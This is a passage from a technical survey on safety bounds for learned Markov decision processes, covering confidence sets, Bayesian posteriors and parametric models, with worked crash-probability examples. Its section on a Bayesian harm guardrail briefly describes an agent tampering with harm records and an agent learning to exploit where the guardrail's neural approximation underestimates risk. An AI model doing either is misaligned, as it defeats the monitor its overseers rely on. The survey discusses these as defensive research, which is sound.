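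Akshay and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn such a certificate or check a proposed one with a number of samples that depends only on δ and the size of the MDP. The only transition towards the target may again be too rare to appear in the data. If p_min is known, an algorithm can learn a model accurate enough that its certificate also holds in the true MDP. Their accuracy condition is stricter than necessary, and in their experiments certificates often remained valid when the model did not meet it. The result concerns probabilities of exactly 1, so it can show that every job ends but not how many end in a crash.

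### Learning when several agents act

In a game with several agents, no single player controls which combinations of actions the learner sees. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) covers games in which two players act simultaneously and may have different goals. It assumes that one central learner controls both players during learning and knows the states, actions, rewards and which transitions are possible. Its L1 confidence sets are valid in all rounds at once, so checking the results repeatedly does not push the probability of error above the stated bound.

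The algorithm plans its exploration with a robust MDP, in which it maximises the worst-case chance of reaching a combination of state and actions that it has not yet sampled enough. It then returns either an approximate Nash equilibrium, whose total reward is nearly as high as in the best exact equilibrium if one exists, or a proof that no exact equilibrium exists in memoryless strategies. The number of simulated runs grows in proportion to

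R² H⁴ |S|² |A| / (p_reach ε²),

apart from logarithmic factors. R is the largest reward per step, H is the number of steps, and p_reach is the smallest probability with which the learner can reach a relevant combination of state and actions.

For goals without a step limit, He and Parker also assume that some joint strategy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, and they replace H with an effective horizon. Their requirement that p_reach be positive is stronger than it first appears, because they define p_reach as the worst case over all models with the same possible transitions. Even the machine fails this requirement, because a model with the same possible transitions can make faults so rare that the chance of reaching Fault before the job ends is arbitrarily close to 0.

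In tests on six small games, the algorithm's strategies achieved the value of an exact equilibrium whenever one existed. In one game without an equilibrium, the algorithm reported this in all ten trials, and in another it returned an approximate equilibrium, which the guarantee permits. In the four games used to compare exploration methods, it needed between 5.9 million and 43 million runs of the game. Choosing actions at random took 730 million in the hardest of these. That many runs are feasible in a simulator but not with real aircraft or cars.

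### Unsafe states during learning

All these guarantees concern the final policy or the reported bound and do not limit what happens while the learner collects data. Kueffner and colleagues state that their method explicitly explores unsafe states. It may even steer towards them, because its sampling favours actions with the highest computed chance of reaching the goal, and the goal is Crash when the method is used to find the highest unsafe probability under any policy. This is an efficient way to find danger in a simulator, but a physical machine would crash during data collection.

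A shield can reduce this risk by blocking actions that appear too dangerous before the learner tries them. It requires some initial information about the danger, which can come from a conservative model, earlier records or a policy already known to be acceptable. Blocking an action also prevents the learner from collecting data about it. If a shield allows only cautious running, the intervals for crashes after a fault keep shrinking and the upper bound for the cautious policy keeps falling, but the intervals for fast running do not narrow. The engineer can then guarantee that the machine is safe enough without finding out whether running it fast would be safer.

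## Bayesian posteriors and how they compare with confidence sets

The confidence methods of the last two sections treat the true transition probabilities as fixed and the data as random. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, point out that a Bayesian analysis instead treats the data as fixed and the true probabilities as random. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. This lets the analyst use earlier knowledge and state the probability that a particular machine is safe, but that probability depends on the prior.

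### Dirichlet priors

The usual prior for one state and action is a Dirichlet distribution. It has a positive number αᵢ for each possible next state, and its density is proportional to the product of the terms pᵢ^(αᵢ − 1). The likelihood of the records has the same form, with the counts kᵢ as exponents, so the posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, with αᵢ + kᵢ in place of αᵢ. The prior mean of pᵢ is αᵢ divided by the sum of all the α's, so the α's act like counts from imaginary earlier records. If every αᵢ is 1, the prior is uniform.

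Suppose the engineer has records of 600 fast steps, of which 60 ended in Done, 12 in Fault and 528 in Work. With a uniform prior, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 61, 13 and 529, and the mean fault probability is 13/603, or about 0.0216. The fault probability alone has a beta posterior (the Dirichlet distribution for two outcomes) with parameters 13 and 590.

### Three safety statements from one posterior

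The simplest summary of the risk is the unsafe probability averaged over the posterior. A more cautious one is a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile, which the engineer estimates by sampling many models from the posterior and computing the unsafe probability in each. The engineer can also build a credible set of models that holds 95% of the posterior probability and use robust value iteration to solve for the worst case over that set.

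Assume that the crash probability in Fault is known to be 0.05 and that the probabilities for cautious running are also known, so that cautious always has an unsafe probability of 0.0119. The credible set here combines a lower limit for Done and an upper limit for Fault, each of which fails with posterior probability 2.5%. For fast running, the results are:

| Fast steps recorded | Average | 95% quantile | Worst case over the credible set |
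|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.0107 | 0.0166 | 0.0216 |
| 7,500 (in the same proportions) | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0124 |

After 600 steps, fast is better than cautious only on average. After 7,500 steps it is also better by the quantile, but cautious is still better by the credible set. The credible set gives a higher value than the quantile because, like the intervals in earlier sections, it lets the lowest probability of Done and the highest probability of Fault occur together. For a given policy, the worst case over a 95% credible set is never below the 95% quantile, since at least 95% of the posterior lies in models no worse than that worst case.

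The average is the probability, given the prior and the records, that the next job ends in a crash. This may be all the engineer needs for one job, but the quantile and the credible set are more informative for many identical machines, because an error in the model affects every machine at once.

### What the 95% refers to

For a set U(D) computed from data D, with true model M, the two guarantees are:

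Confidence set: Pr over D [ M in U(D) ] ≥ 1 − δ, for every M.

Credible set: Pr over M [ M in U(D), given D ] ≥ 1 − δ, for every D.

A 95% confidence set contains the true model at least 95% of the time for every machine, however improbable, but it may be unreliable for particular records. The 95% guarantee of a credible set holds for any set of records, but only on average over the machines that could have produced them, weighted by the prior, so the set can miss the true model most of the time for a machine with low prior probability. If a factory produces machines with the frequencies that the prior describes, both kinds of set contain the true model in at least 95% of cases overall.

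The difference also matters when the engineer chooses a policy after seeing the data. A confidence statement about that policy normally has to cover every policy the engineer might have chosen. A Bayesian analysis conditions on the data, which fixes the chosen policy, so that policy's 95% quantile remains valid without correction for the other policies.

### A thousand visits without a crash

Suppose the machine has visited Fault 1,000 times and never crashed. The one-sided 95% upper limits for the crash probability are:

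| Method | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0030 |
| Uniform prior | 0.0030 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.0019 |
| Prior worth 10,000 crash-free visits | 0.00027 |

After 1,000 visits with no crash, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the crash probability is the value of c for which (1 − c)¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.05. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the crash probability exceeds c is (1 − c)¹⁰⁰¹, so the limit is almost identical. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior as a neutral choice, but it sets both α's to 1/2, which puts more weight near 0 and 1 and makes it noticeably more optimistic for rare events. If the true crash probability is 0.002, 13.5% of engineers would see no crash in 1,000 visits and report the Jeffreys limit of 0.0019, which is too low. A 95% confidence limit may be too low in at most 5% of cases.

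The choice between these two priors matters much less once the records include crashes. With 10 crashes in 200 faults, the upper limit is 0.083 for both Clopper-Pearson and the uniform prior, and 0.080 for the Jeffreys prior. The Jeffreys limit is 4% below Clopper-Pearson, compared with 36% when there are no crashes.

The posterior probability of at least one crash in the next 1,000 visits also depends on the prior. It is 50% with the uniform prior and 29% with the Jeffreys prior. Treating the average crash probability under the uniform prior, 1/1,002, as the known value would give 63%. This is too high because the calculation does not account for how each further visit without a crash makes a low crash probability more likely.

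A strong prior has the largest effect. The limit of 0.00027 is reasonable if the 10,000 extra visits are real records from identical machines, but if they express an expert's optimism, the claim depends mostly on that optimism. To claim a crash probability below one in a million from data alone, an engineer needs about three million visits without a crash, so the same claim based on a few thousand visits depends almost entirely on the prior.

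Even a uniform prior can be strongly optimistic. If an action has 100 possible next states and every αᵢ is 1, then before seeing any data the analyst is 95% sure that the probability of moving to Crash is below 0.030. If Crash is missing from the list of next states, its posterior probability stays at 0 whatever the machine does later, unless the analyst changes the model.

### Stopping early

The posterior depends only on the records, so a 95% credible set still contains 95% of the posterior probability even if the engineer stopped collecting records because the result looked good. But the set's error rate for a particular machine can then rise far above 5%.

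In the buyer's test from the previous section, a machine passes if fewer than 10% of its faults end in a crash. Suppose the engineer uses a uniform prior, checks after every fault, and approves the machine once the posterior probability that it meets the requirement reaches 95%. If none of the faults ends in a crash, approval takes 28 faults. As with the repeated confidence limits, the engineer is certain to eventually approve a machine whose true crash probability is exactly 0.10.

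Now suppose the machines' crash probabilities really are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then at most 5% of the approved machines fail the requirement, however often the engineer checks. Since only 10% of all machines meet the requirement, the engineer approves at most 0.6% of those that don't. Most of the wrongly approved machines have crash probabilities just above the limit. The Bayesian guarantee still holds with early stopping, but only on average over the prior, so if a supplier delivers only machines with a crash probability of 0.10, every approval is wrong.

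The confidence sequence in the previous section uses the same calculation but avoids this dependence. Its gambler predicted crashes with a uniform prior, and the set contains every value whose posterior density is at least δ times its prior density. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true value at all times, even if the prior is badly wrong. After 1,000 visits without a crash, the set's upper limit is 0.0099, more than three times the credible limit of 0.0030.

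### The posterior probability of meeting a requirement

An engineer may only need to know whether a system meets a fixed limit. In *Data-efficient Bayesian verification of parametric Markov chains*, Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2016) first compute the set of parameter values for which the system meets the limit, then update a Dirichlet prior from recorded transitions. They report the posterior probability of that set as their confidence that the system meets the limit.

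For fast running with known probabilities in Work, the unsafe probability is at most 0.02 as long as the crash probability in Fault is at most 0.102. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the crash probability is at most 0.102 is 90% after 20 faults without a crash.

Polgreen and colleagues compared their Bayesian method with statistical model checking, which records only whether each run satisfied the property. On a chain with four states, their method needed about a tenth of the data for the same confidence. Statistical model checking discards runs that end before the property is decided, whereas the Bayesian method also uses the transitions in those runs. It can use them because the analyst supplies the structure of the chain, so the difference in data needed reflects that knowledge as well as the Bayesian calculation.

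Both methods did worst when the true parameter lay on the boundary between meeting and missing the requirement. Polgreen and colleagues explain that half of the posterior then lies on each side, which gives a confidence of 0.5, but this is right only on average because the peak of the posterior moves with the data. With large samples, the reported confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across data sets, so it exceeds 0.95 in about 5% of them, however much data the engineer collects.

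*Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues, 2017) extends the approach to models with actions and adds a way to choose which data to collect. Before each batch, the program predicts how the confidence would change under every deterministic memoryless policy and follows the policy expected to move it furthest from 0.5. In tests on a small model, this gave more accurate answers than a randomly chosen policy or random actions, except near the boundary. Checking every policy limits the method to models with few actions. Neither paper proves an error rate over repeated data sets, because both define confidence as a posterior probability.

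### Sets that need not contain the true model

Petrik and Russell start with a credible version of the L1 set. For each state and action, they take the smallest L1 set around the posterior mean that contains 1 − δ/(|S||A|) of the posterior probability. By the union bound, the worst case over these sets is a valid bound for all policies at once, given the prior.

Petrik and Russell then argue that such sets are larger than necessary. Their second method, RSVF, is like the value test in the previous section in that it only bounds the average of V over the next states, and only for the value function it finally computes. With the required posterior probability, the set therefore only has to contain some distribution whose average is at least as bad as the true one's, rather than the true distribution itself. Because the set and the value function depend on each other, RSVF alternates between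 them until they are consistent. Petrik and Russell prove that the result is valid if the algorithm stops, but it may not stop, in which case they suggest going back to credible sets where needed.

Their theorems give lower bounds on discounted rewards, but the same argument gives upper bounds on the machine's unsafe probability. With 7,500 fast steps and all other probabilities known, the tightest bound this approach allows is 0.0115, which is the 95% quantile. The credible set gives 0.0124. With several uncertain states, the bound is usually above the quantile because the method still divides δ among them.

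In a test with a single state and five possible next states, the acceptable error rate was 5%. Across 200 simulated data sets, bounds from Hoeffding's inequality and from credible sets were never wrong, while RSVF's bounds were wrong in 5% of them. On two complete MDPs, RSVF's bounds were tighter than the others and never wrong, which suggests that they were still too cautious. The single-state test does not show what happens when the prior is wrong, because the researchers drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used. They also represented each posterior by 1,000 samples. One of the MDPs has 20 states and two actions, so at 90% confidence the size of each credible set depends on the two or three most extreme samples.

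### Intervals that adapt to change

Conditions may change while a system is running, and old data can then be misleading. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, describe linearly updating intervals, which can move and widen again when new data contradict them. Each transition has a lower and an upper bound, and both follow the same rule. After N visits with k occurrences of the transition,

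new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N).

The number n measures the strength of the prior in imaginary visits. It has two values, which start at 5 and 10 in the experiments. The rule uses the larger value if the observed frequencies agree with the current intervals and the smaller one if they don't, so contradictory data get more weight. Both values then increase by N.

Suilen and colleagues prove that all lower bounds stay above zero and that the intervals always allow at least one valid distribution. If the system does not change, the intervals also converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit. These results do not guarantee that the intervals contain the true probabilities at any given time. An interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the random error of an observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√N, so with more data the interval becomes less likely to contain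 the true value. Suppose the crash probability in Fault is 0.05 and the engineer updates the initial interval of 0.0001 to 0.9999 once, with 10,000 faults. The new interval is 0.001 wide, and its upper end lies below the true value in a third of all data sets.

The paper offers intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative with a PAC guarantee, but the printed formula does not support that guarantee. It divides the half-width by the number of transitions, whereas the union bound requires dividing the permitted error rate. With 10,000 fast steps, an error rate of 1% and five uncertain transitions, the half-width for Done would be 0.0033. The observed frequency differs from the true value of 0.10 by more than that in 28% of data sets. Kueffner and colleagues object to a different problem, the reuse of the full error rate in every round.

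The linearly updating intervals led to an optimal policy before any of the three other methods did on all the test environments, which included an aircraft collision problem and a chain of 30 states. On the chain, this took about 100 runs, while an established reinforcement learning algorithm needed more than 100,000. The worst-case values were usually, but not always, conservative estimates of the policies' true performance.

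Suilen and colleagues cap the strength of the prior so that the intervals can adapt when the transition probabilities change. Suppose the machine has gone through 1,000 faults without a crash, wear then raises its crash probability to 0.10, and ten of the next 100 faults end in a crash. Without a cap, the interval moves to between 0.009 and 0.014. With a cap of 50 on the smaller strength, it moves to between 0.067 and 0.068, which is much closer to 0.10 but still excludes it. In their experiment, they swapped the transition probabilities of the chain partway through, and only the linearly updating intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the change. The method is therefore useful for finding good policies in a changing system, but its worst-case values are not safety bounds with a stated confidence.

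### The worst among plausible hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a Bayesian bound as a guardrail for AI systems. Before an agent acts, a separate predictor estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if that probability could be too high. The predictor considers a list of hypotheses about how the world works, each with a prior weight. It uses the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible given the data, because an average over all of them could hide a true hypothesis that predicts harm but has little weight.

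To decide which hypotheses are plausible, the method ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and in every situation,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any hypothesis kept.

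The proof resembles the one for confidence sequences. If one of the hypotheses generates the data, the inverse of its posterior weight does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this weight ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ, and the method keeps the hypothesis as long as the weight has not fallen below that threshold. This bound holds even if the observations depend on each other and on the agent's actions, and the engineer may stop at any time.

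The theorem needs a finite or countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one with positive prior weight. To choose α, the analyst must also know a lower bound on that weight. The same proof shows that the analyst can avoid needing this bound by keeping every hypothesis whose posterior weight is at least δ times its prior weight. With densities instead of weights, this is the rule behind the confidence sequence above, which also works for Dirichlet priors. Under this rule, hypotheses with tiny prior weights are as hard to rule out as any others, so a long list may always contain a very pessimistic one.

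A second theorem, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, uses the single hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. From some number of observations on, this hypothesis gives harm at least as high a probability as the true hypothesis does. That number is unknown, so the bound may fail at any given time.

Suppose the crash probability in Fault is either 0.03 or 0.07, with equal prior weights. The unsafe probability for fast running is then 0.0060 or 0.0138, respectively. After 20 faults without a crash, the product rule already switches to the lower value. If the true crash probability is 0.07, the chance of seeing 20 such faults in a row is 23%, and the engineer then reports less than half the true risk. With δ = 0.05, the first theorem allows α = 0.024, which keeps the higher value in use until 88 faults in a row have passed without a crash.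 If the true crash probability is 0.07, the chance of that is 0.2%.

Neither theorem applies if the true hypothesis is not on the list. If the real crash probability is 0.10, the posterior settles on 0.07, and the reported bound stays at 0.0138, below the true unsafe probability of 0.0196. In another example, from Bengio and colleagues, a fair coin produces the data but the list contains only two coins with opposite biases, so the posterior swings between them forever.

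The guardrails were tested on a simulated choice among ten actions, where an episode ends in an explosion if the reward exceeds a threshold. There were 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so 95% confidence requires α below 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but also earned little reward. With middling values of α, it performed much like the average over the posterior, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that were in fact dangerous. Limiting the risk of each action does not keep the risk of a whole episode low. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion during the episode is 93%.

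Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, because even with unlimited data some simple hypothesis may classify harmless actions as harmful. The data also include only recorded harm. As long as the recording works, a hypothesis that predicts harm and one that predicts records of harm fit every observation equally well, and an agent might cause harm while tampering with the records. If α is small enough, the method keeps both hypotheses until the recording first fails, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the true hypothesis classifies tampering as harm.

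Both theorems also assume an exact posterior. The engineer can compute it from the machine's transition counts by addition, but a neural network would have to approximate the posterior for an AI system's model of the world. Neither theorem covers the network's approximation errors, and an agent that learns to get its actions approved may find the cases in which the network underestimates the risk.

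## Models whose transition probabilities share unknown parameters

The methods of the last three sections mostly treat each transition distribution as a separate unknown, but in many systems one unknown quantity affects several distributions. For example, if a rover reports to its controller over an unreliable satellite channel, the channel's reliability affects the transition probabilities wherever the rover drives. A model that includes this dependence rules out combinations of transition probabilities that cannot occur together, which gives a tighter bound from the same data. However, the uncertainty set is generally no longer rectangular, so the worst case is harder to compute, and the bound is valid only if the assumed dependence is real.

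### Formulas instead of numbers

A parametric Markov chain labels its transitions with formulas in unknown parameters, such as x, 1 − x or xy. A parametric MDP does the same for each action in each state. Choosing a value for each parameter turns the model into an ordinary chain or MDP. A parameter that occurs in several formulas has the same value in all of them. Bart and colleagues point out that interval Markov chains cannot express this dependency. The parameters keep their values throughout a run, so the uncertainty is static.

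Suppose the machine always runs fast and finishes its job with a known probability of 0.10 per step, while the fault probability f and the crash probability c are unknown. State elimination derives a formula for the unsafe probability by removing one state at a time:

1. Bypass Fault. Work now leads to Crash with probability fc, and the probability of staying in Work becomes 0.90 − f + f(1 − c) = 0.90 − fc.
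2. Remove the loop at Work. The machine eventually leaves Work, so dividing the other probabilities by the chance of leaving, 0.10 + fc, gives the chance of each outcome.

The result is

V(Work) = fc/(0.10 + fc),

which is the formula from the first section with d = 0.10. The engineer can now insert any values of f and c without solving the equations again.

In larger models, the formulas can become very long. If a system has to pass n checkpoints and fails at the i-th with probability xᵢ, it passes them all with probability (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ). Multiplied out, this product has 2ⁿ terms, or over a million for 20 parameters. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) reports that computing the formula takes time exponential in the number of parameters but only polynomial in the number of states. The order in which a tool eliminates states also matters a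 great deal, and tools choose it by rules of thumb. For a circuit model with about 300,000 states, state elimination produced a formula of 4,640 terms in about 90 seconds. Finding the highest value of such a formula over a range of parameters is a further problem.

### A detector that links two probabilities

Suppose the sensitivity of the machine's fault detector is unknown. A more sensitive detector declares more faults, but a smaller fraction of them are fatal. The engineer knows that c = 0.08 − 1.5f and that f lies between 0.01 and 0.03, so c lies between 0.035 and 0.065.

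The unsafe probability rises with the product fc, which is now 0.08f − 1.5f². The product is highest at f = 0.0267, where c is 0.04 and the unsafe probability is 0.0106. If the engineer ignores the link and treats f and c as independent, the worst case combines f = 0.03 with c = 0.065, and the unsafe probability rises to 0.0191. Accounting for the link lowers the bound by almost half.

The worst value of a shared parameter can lie between the ends of its range. The unsafe probability is 0.0065 at one end of the range for f and 0.0104 at the other, so an engineer who checked only the ends would report a bound of 0.0104 instead of 0.0106. In other models, the error can be much larger. The bound of 0.0106 holds only if f is the same in Work and Fault. If f can differ between them, the bound is 0.0191.

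### Safe parameter values and safe policies

Parameter synthesis searches for parameter values that meet a requirement. If the unsafe probability may be at most 0.01, the formula requires fc to be at most 0.00101, which the detector achieves when f is at most about 0.0205. An engineer who can adjust the detector's sensitivity needs only one suitable value, such as f = 0.02. If the sensitivity is fixed but unknown, every possible value has to meet the limit, and for this machine some do not.

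Suilen and colleagues note that, in models with actions, parameter synthesis and robust policies put the quantifiers in opposite orders. In parameter synthesis, the question is whether some parameter values meet the requirement under every policy, which suits a designer who controls the parameters but not how people will use the system. A robust policy is a single policy that meets the requirement for every parameter value, which suits an operator who cannot control or observe the parameters.

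It also matters whether the operator learns the parameter before choosing a policy. Suppose one of two buttons crashes a machine, and the parameter determines which. Each parameter value has a safe policy, but no single policy is safe for both. Showing that each value has a safe policy is therefore weaker than a robust guarantee, which requires one policy that is safe for every value.

Parameter synthesis reduces to the existential theory of the reals (ETR), the problem of deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The reduction is the same as for the static problems described earlier, with the parameters and the values V(s) as unknowns. The class of problems that reduce to ETR, also called ETR, contains NP and lies within PSPACE. ETR also reduces to parameter synthesis. A polynomial can be rewritten so that it contains only positive multiples of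 products of factors such as x and 1 − x. A chain then selects one of these products at random and takes one step for each of its factors, so its probability of reaching a target equals the polynomial, up to scaling and a constant.

For deciding whether some parameter values keep a probability on the right side of a limit, the results are:

| Model | Fixed number of parameters | Any number of parameters |
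|---|---|---|
| Parametric chain | polynomial time | ETR-complete |
| Parametric MDP, memoryless deterministic policies | NP-complete | ETR-complete |

In 2022, Jansen and colleagues listed the case of an MDP with a fixed number of parameters as open, but Suilen and colleagues reported it as NP-complete in 2024. The table covers limits that the probability is allowed to equal. A safety proof has to show that no parameter values push the probability above the limit. According to Jansen and colleagues, finding values that do is NP-hard, so proving that none exist is coNP-hard.

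### Parameter lifting and region splitting

Parameter lifting avoids the long formulas by computing a bound that may be too high and then refining it. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, start from a region that gives each parameter an interval, and proceed in two steps:

1. Give every state its own copy of each parameter, so that the copies may have different values.
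2. Replace each copy with a choice between the lowest and the highest value in its interval.

The result is an ordinary MDP in which nature chooses the value of each copy. Its highest unsafe probability is an upper bound on that of the original chain, because nature can still give all copies the same value. If the original model already has actions, the result is a game between the operator and nature.

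Checking only the extreme values is correct here, although it was not for the detector. If all other copies are held fixed, the unsafe probability is a ratio of two linear functions of the remaining copy. Such a ratio only rises or only falls over the interval, so its highest value is at one end. The argument requires that no parameter is raised to a power above one in a transition formula. Quatmann and colleagues say this holds for all the standard test models they found.

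For the detector, nature chooses f = 0.03 in Work and f = 0.01 in Fault, which gives 0.0191 again. Splitting the region reduces the error because the copies can then differ less. The engineer computes a bound for each part and takes the highest:

| Equal parts of the range of f | Highest bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0191 |
| 2 | 0.0148 |
| 4 | 0.0126 |
| 8 | 0.0116 |
| 16 | 0.0110 |

The bounds approach the true worst case of 0.0106. If the engineer only needs to prove a limit of 0.012, six parts are enough, because the parts of the range below f = 0.02 already meet it after two rounds of splitting.

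Splitting requires much more computation when there are many parameters, because halving every interval once turns a region with ten parameters into 1,024 parts. Quatmann and colleagues measured how long it took to classify 95% of a region as safe or unsafe. A model of an anonymity protocol with 45 million states and two parameters took 49 minutes and 119 parts. A file-transfer model with only 1,304 states but four parameters took 27 minutes and more than 1.25 million parts. Classifying 95% of a region is enough for a safety guarantee only if the engineer can rule out the remaining parameter values some other way.

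Jansen and colleagues recommend parameter lifting if there are at most about 15 parameters or the links between transitions have little effect. But it can be slow even with a single parameter. On a 33-state model of a distributed algorithm, it covered 64% of the region within milliseconds but only another 2% in the next hour, while a general solver for polynomial inequalities covered 99% in 15 seconds.

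### From transition records to parameter values

If the formulas for the transition probabilities are known, an analyst can estimate their unknown parameters from transition records. The simplest method, parameter tying, pools the records of transitions that have the same formula. If a factory model contains ten identical machines and each has 20 recorded faults, the analyst can estimate one crash probability from all 200 faults. Pooling also reduces the number of intervals that must share the permitted error probability. But pooling is not valid for transitions with different formulas, even if the formulas contain the same parameters. In the rover example, the chance of getting a message through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of two channels. The known weights v₁ and v₂ depend on the rover's position, so records from positions with different weights can't be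 pooled.

In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer and colleagues extend the idea to different formulas. They first pool identical formulas and compute a confidence interval for each distinct one. An interval from l to u for the chance of getting a message through then becomes a condition on the parameters:

l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u.

The parameter values that satisfy all such conditions form a set U. If every interval contains its true probability, U contains the true parameters, so U has the same confidence of 1 − δ that the intervals have jointly. Because positions can share parameters, records from one position can narrow the possible probabilities at a position the rover has never visited.

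The earlier records of 10,000 fast steps and 200 faults gave intervals of about 0.0166 to 0.0239 for f and 0.019 to 0.104 for c, each with an error probability of 1%. If c = 0.08 − 1.5f, the interval for f also limits c to between 0.044 and 0.055. The 10,000 fast steps therefore constrain the crash probability more tightly than the 200 faults do.

### Relaxing the set of parameters

U generally couples different states, so computing a robust policy for it is NP-hard. Schnitzer and colleagues propose larger, rectangular sets, which are easier to solve and still give valid bounds. For the detector, assuming again that the machine finishes with probability 0.10 per step, the bounds are:

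| Set | What nature may choose | Extra work | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original intervals | any probabilities within the intervals | none | 0.024 |
| Projection onto formulas | any probabilities within the range each formula has over U | two linear programs per formula, once | 0.0130 |
| Projection onto states and actions | a separate point of U for each state and action | a linear program per state and action in every round | 0.0130 |
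| U itself | one point of U for the whole model | NP-hard in general | 0.0104 |

The two projections give the same bound here because each of the machine's distributions depends on a single number. In general, projecting onto states and actions gives a bound that is at least as tight, because it keeps the links between the probabilities within each distribution. If U has few corners, the analyst can list them once instead of solving a linear program in every round.

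A faster method encloses U in a box with one interval per parameter, using only two linear programs per parameter. However, the box ignores any constraints that link the parameters. Suppose two unknown parameters each lie between 0 and 1, and their average is known to be 1/2. The box contains every pair of values in that range, so it allows any average from 0 to 1. The box can therefore give a worse bound than the original intervals, but intersecting the two sets prevents this.

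These calculations assume that the formulas are linear. If a formula contains a product z = xy, with x between a and b and y between p and q, McCormick envelopes replace it with four linear conditions:

- z ≥ px + ay − ap
- z ≥ qx + by − bq
- z ≤ px + by − bp
- z ≤ qx + ay − aq

Each condition follows from multiplying two factors that cannot be negative; the first, for example, comes from (x − a)(y − p) ≥ 0. For longer products, the method introduces a new variable for each intermediate result. Together, the conditions allow every combination of x, y and z in which z = xy, but also some in which it does not. If f lies between 0.01 and 0.03 and c between 0.03 and 0.07, then at f = 0.02 and c = 0.05 they allow a product between 0.0008 and 0.0012, although the true product is 0.001. Halving the width of both ranges reduces the largest error to a quarter of its size. Schnitzer and colleagues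 therefore use the linear conditions to narrow the range of each variable, recompute the envelopes from the narrower ranges, and repeat.

### When no parameter value fits

U can be empty. If 24 of the 200 faults had ended in a crash, for example, the interval for c would start above 0.06, but the records of ordinary steps and the assumed link limit c to at most 0.055. Separate intervals would not reveal this conflict. If the formulas are correct, the true parameters belong to U with probability at least 1 − δ, so U is empty with probability at most δ. An empty U is therefore evidence against the formulas at significance level δ.

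Schnitzer and colleagues say the analyst can safely fall back on the original intervals if U is empty. This is right for intervals computed separately for each transition. But pooled intervals already assume that certain transitions have equal probabilities, and that assumption may be wrong. If U is empty when the intervals are pooled, the analyst should go back to unpooled counts.

The formulas can be wrong even when the set is not empty. Suppose the true values are f = 0.02 and c = 0.07, so the assumed link is wrong. About 14 of the 200 faults then end in a crash, which gives an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.13 for c. This interval contains the range of 0.044 to 0.055 that the link allows, so the engineer doesn't notice the error and reports a bound of 0.0130 or 0.0104. The true unsafe probability is 0.0138, which is above both of these bounds but below the bound of 0.024 from the original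 intervals.

### Tests on models with up to 1.7 million states

Schnitzer and colleagues built these sets into PRISM and compared them on six kinds of model, each in three sizes. For each model, they sampled 100,000 runs with randomly chosen actions and computed all the sets from the same data, with a confidence of 0.999. They then calculated the lowest and highest value that each set allows for the policy that is optimal in the true model. The table gives the difference between the two, divided by the true value, for the largest version of each model:

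| Model | States | Original intervals | Box | Projection onto formulas | Projection onto states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 294,458 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Betting game | 93,825 | 3.98 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Customer engagement | 19,994 | 0.15 | 15.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.06 | over 2 hours |
| Underwater glider | 4,757 | 464 | 0.01 | 0.01 | over 2 hours |
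| Two parallel betting games | 151,556 | 3.39 | 0.22 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

For the rover, the original intervals show only that the probability of success is between 0 and 0.877. Projecting onto formulas narrows the range to 0.599 to 0.635. This took 38 minutes, compared with 36 for the original intervals. The method timed out on the largest pair of betting games because that model has 185,209 different formulas, each of which needs two linear programs. The box still worked on that model, but for customer engagement it was far worse than the original intervals.

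The researchers also tested ellipsoids fitted directly to the parameters. They conclude that projected intervals are consistently tighter, but on the largest aircraft model, the ellipsoid, also projected onto formulas, gives a narrower range for the probability of success (0.768 to 0.844) than the projected intervals do (0.754 to 0.850).

All these comparisons favour methods that use the formulas, because the test data come from models in which the formulas are exactly right. They show how much a correct formula helps, but not how often engineers can write one down. They also evaluate a policy that a learner would not know, so the table measures how tight the sets are, not how good the learned policies would be.

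A second experiment tested learning on smaller models, with 99 to 5,139 states. The program recomputed the uncertainty set whenever the number of visits to some state and action doubled, then followed the policy that would be best under the most favourable parameters. Projecting onto states and actions gave the strongest guarantees throughout, in some cases with about a tenth as many runs as the original intervals needed. Projecting onto formulas was nearly as good. The confidence was again 0.999, but the paper's theorem assumes a fixed data set, so a strict guarantee would need something like the confidence sequences described earlier.

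### From sampled environments to the next one

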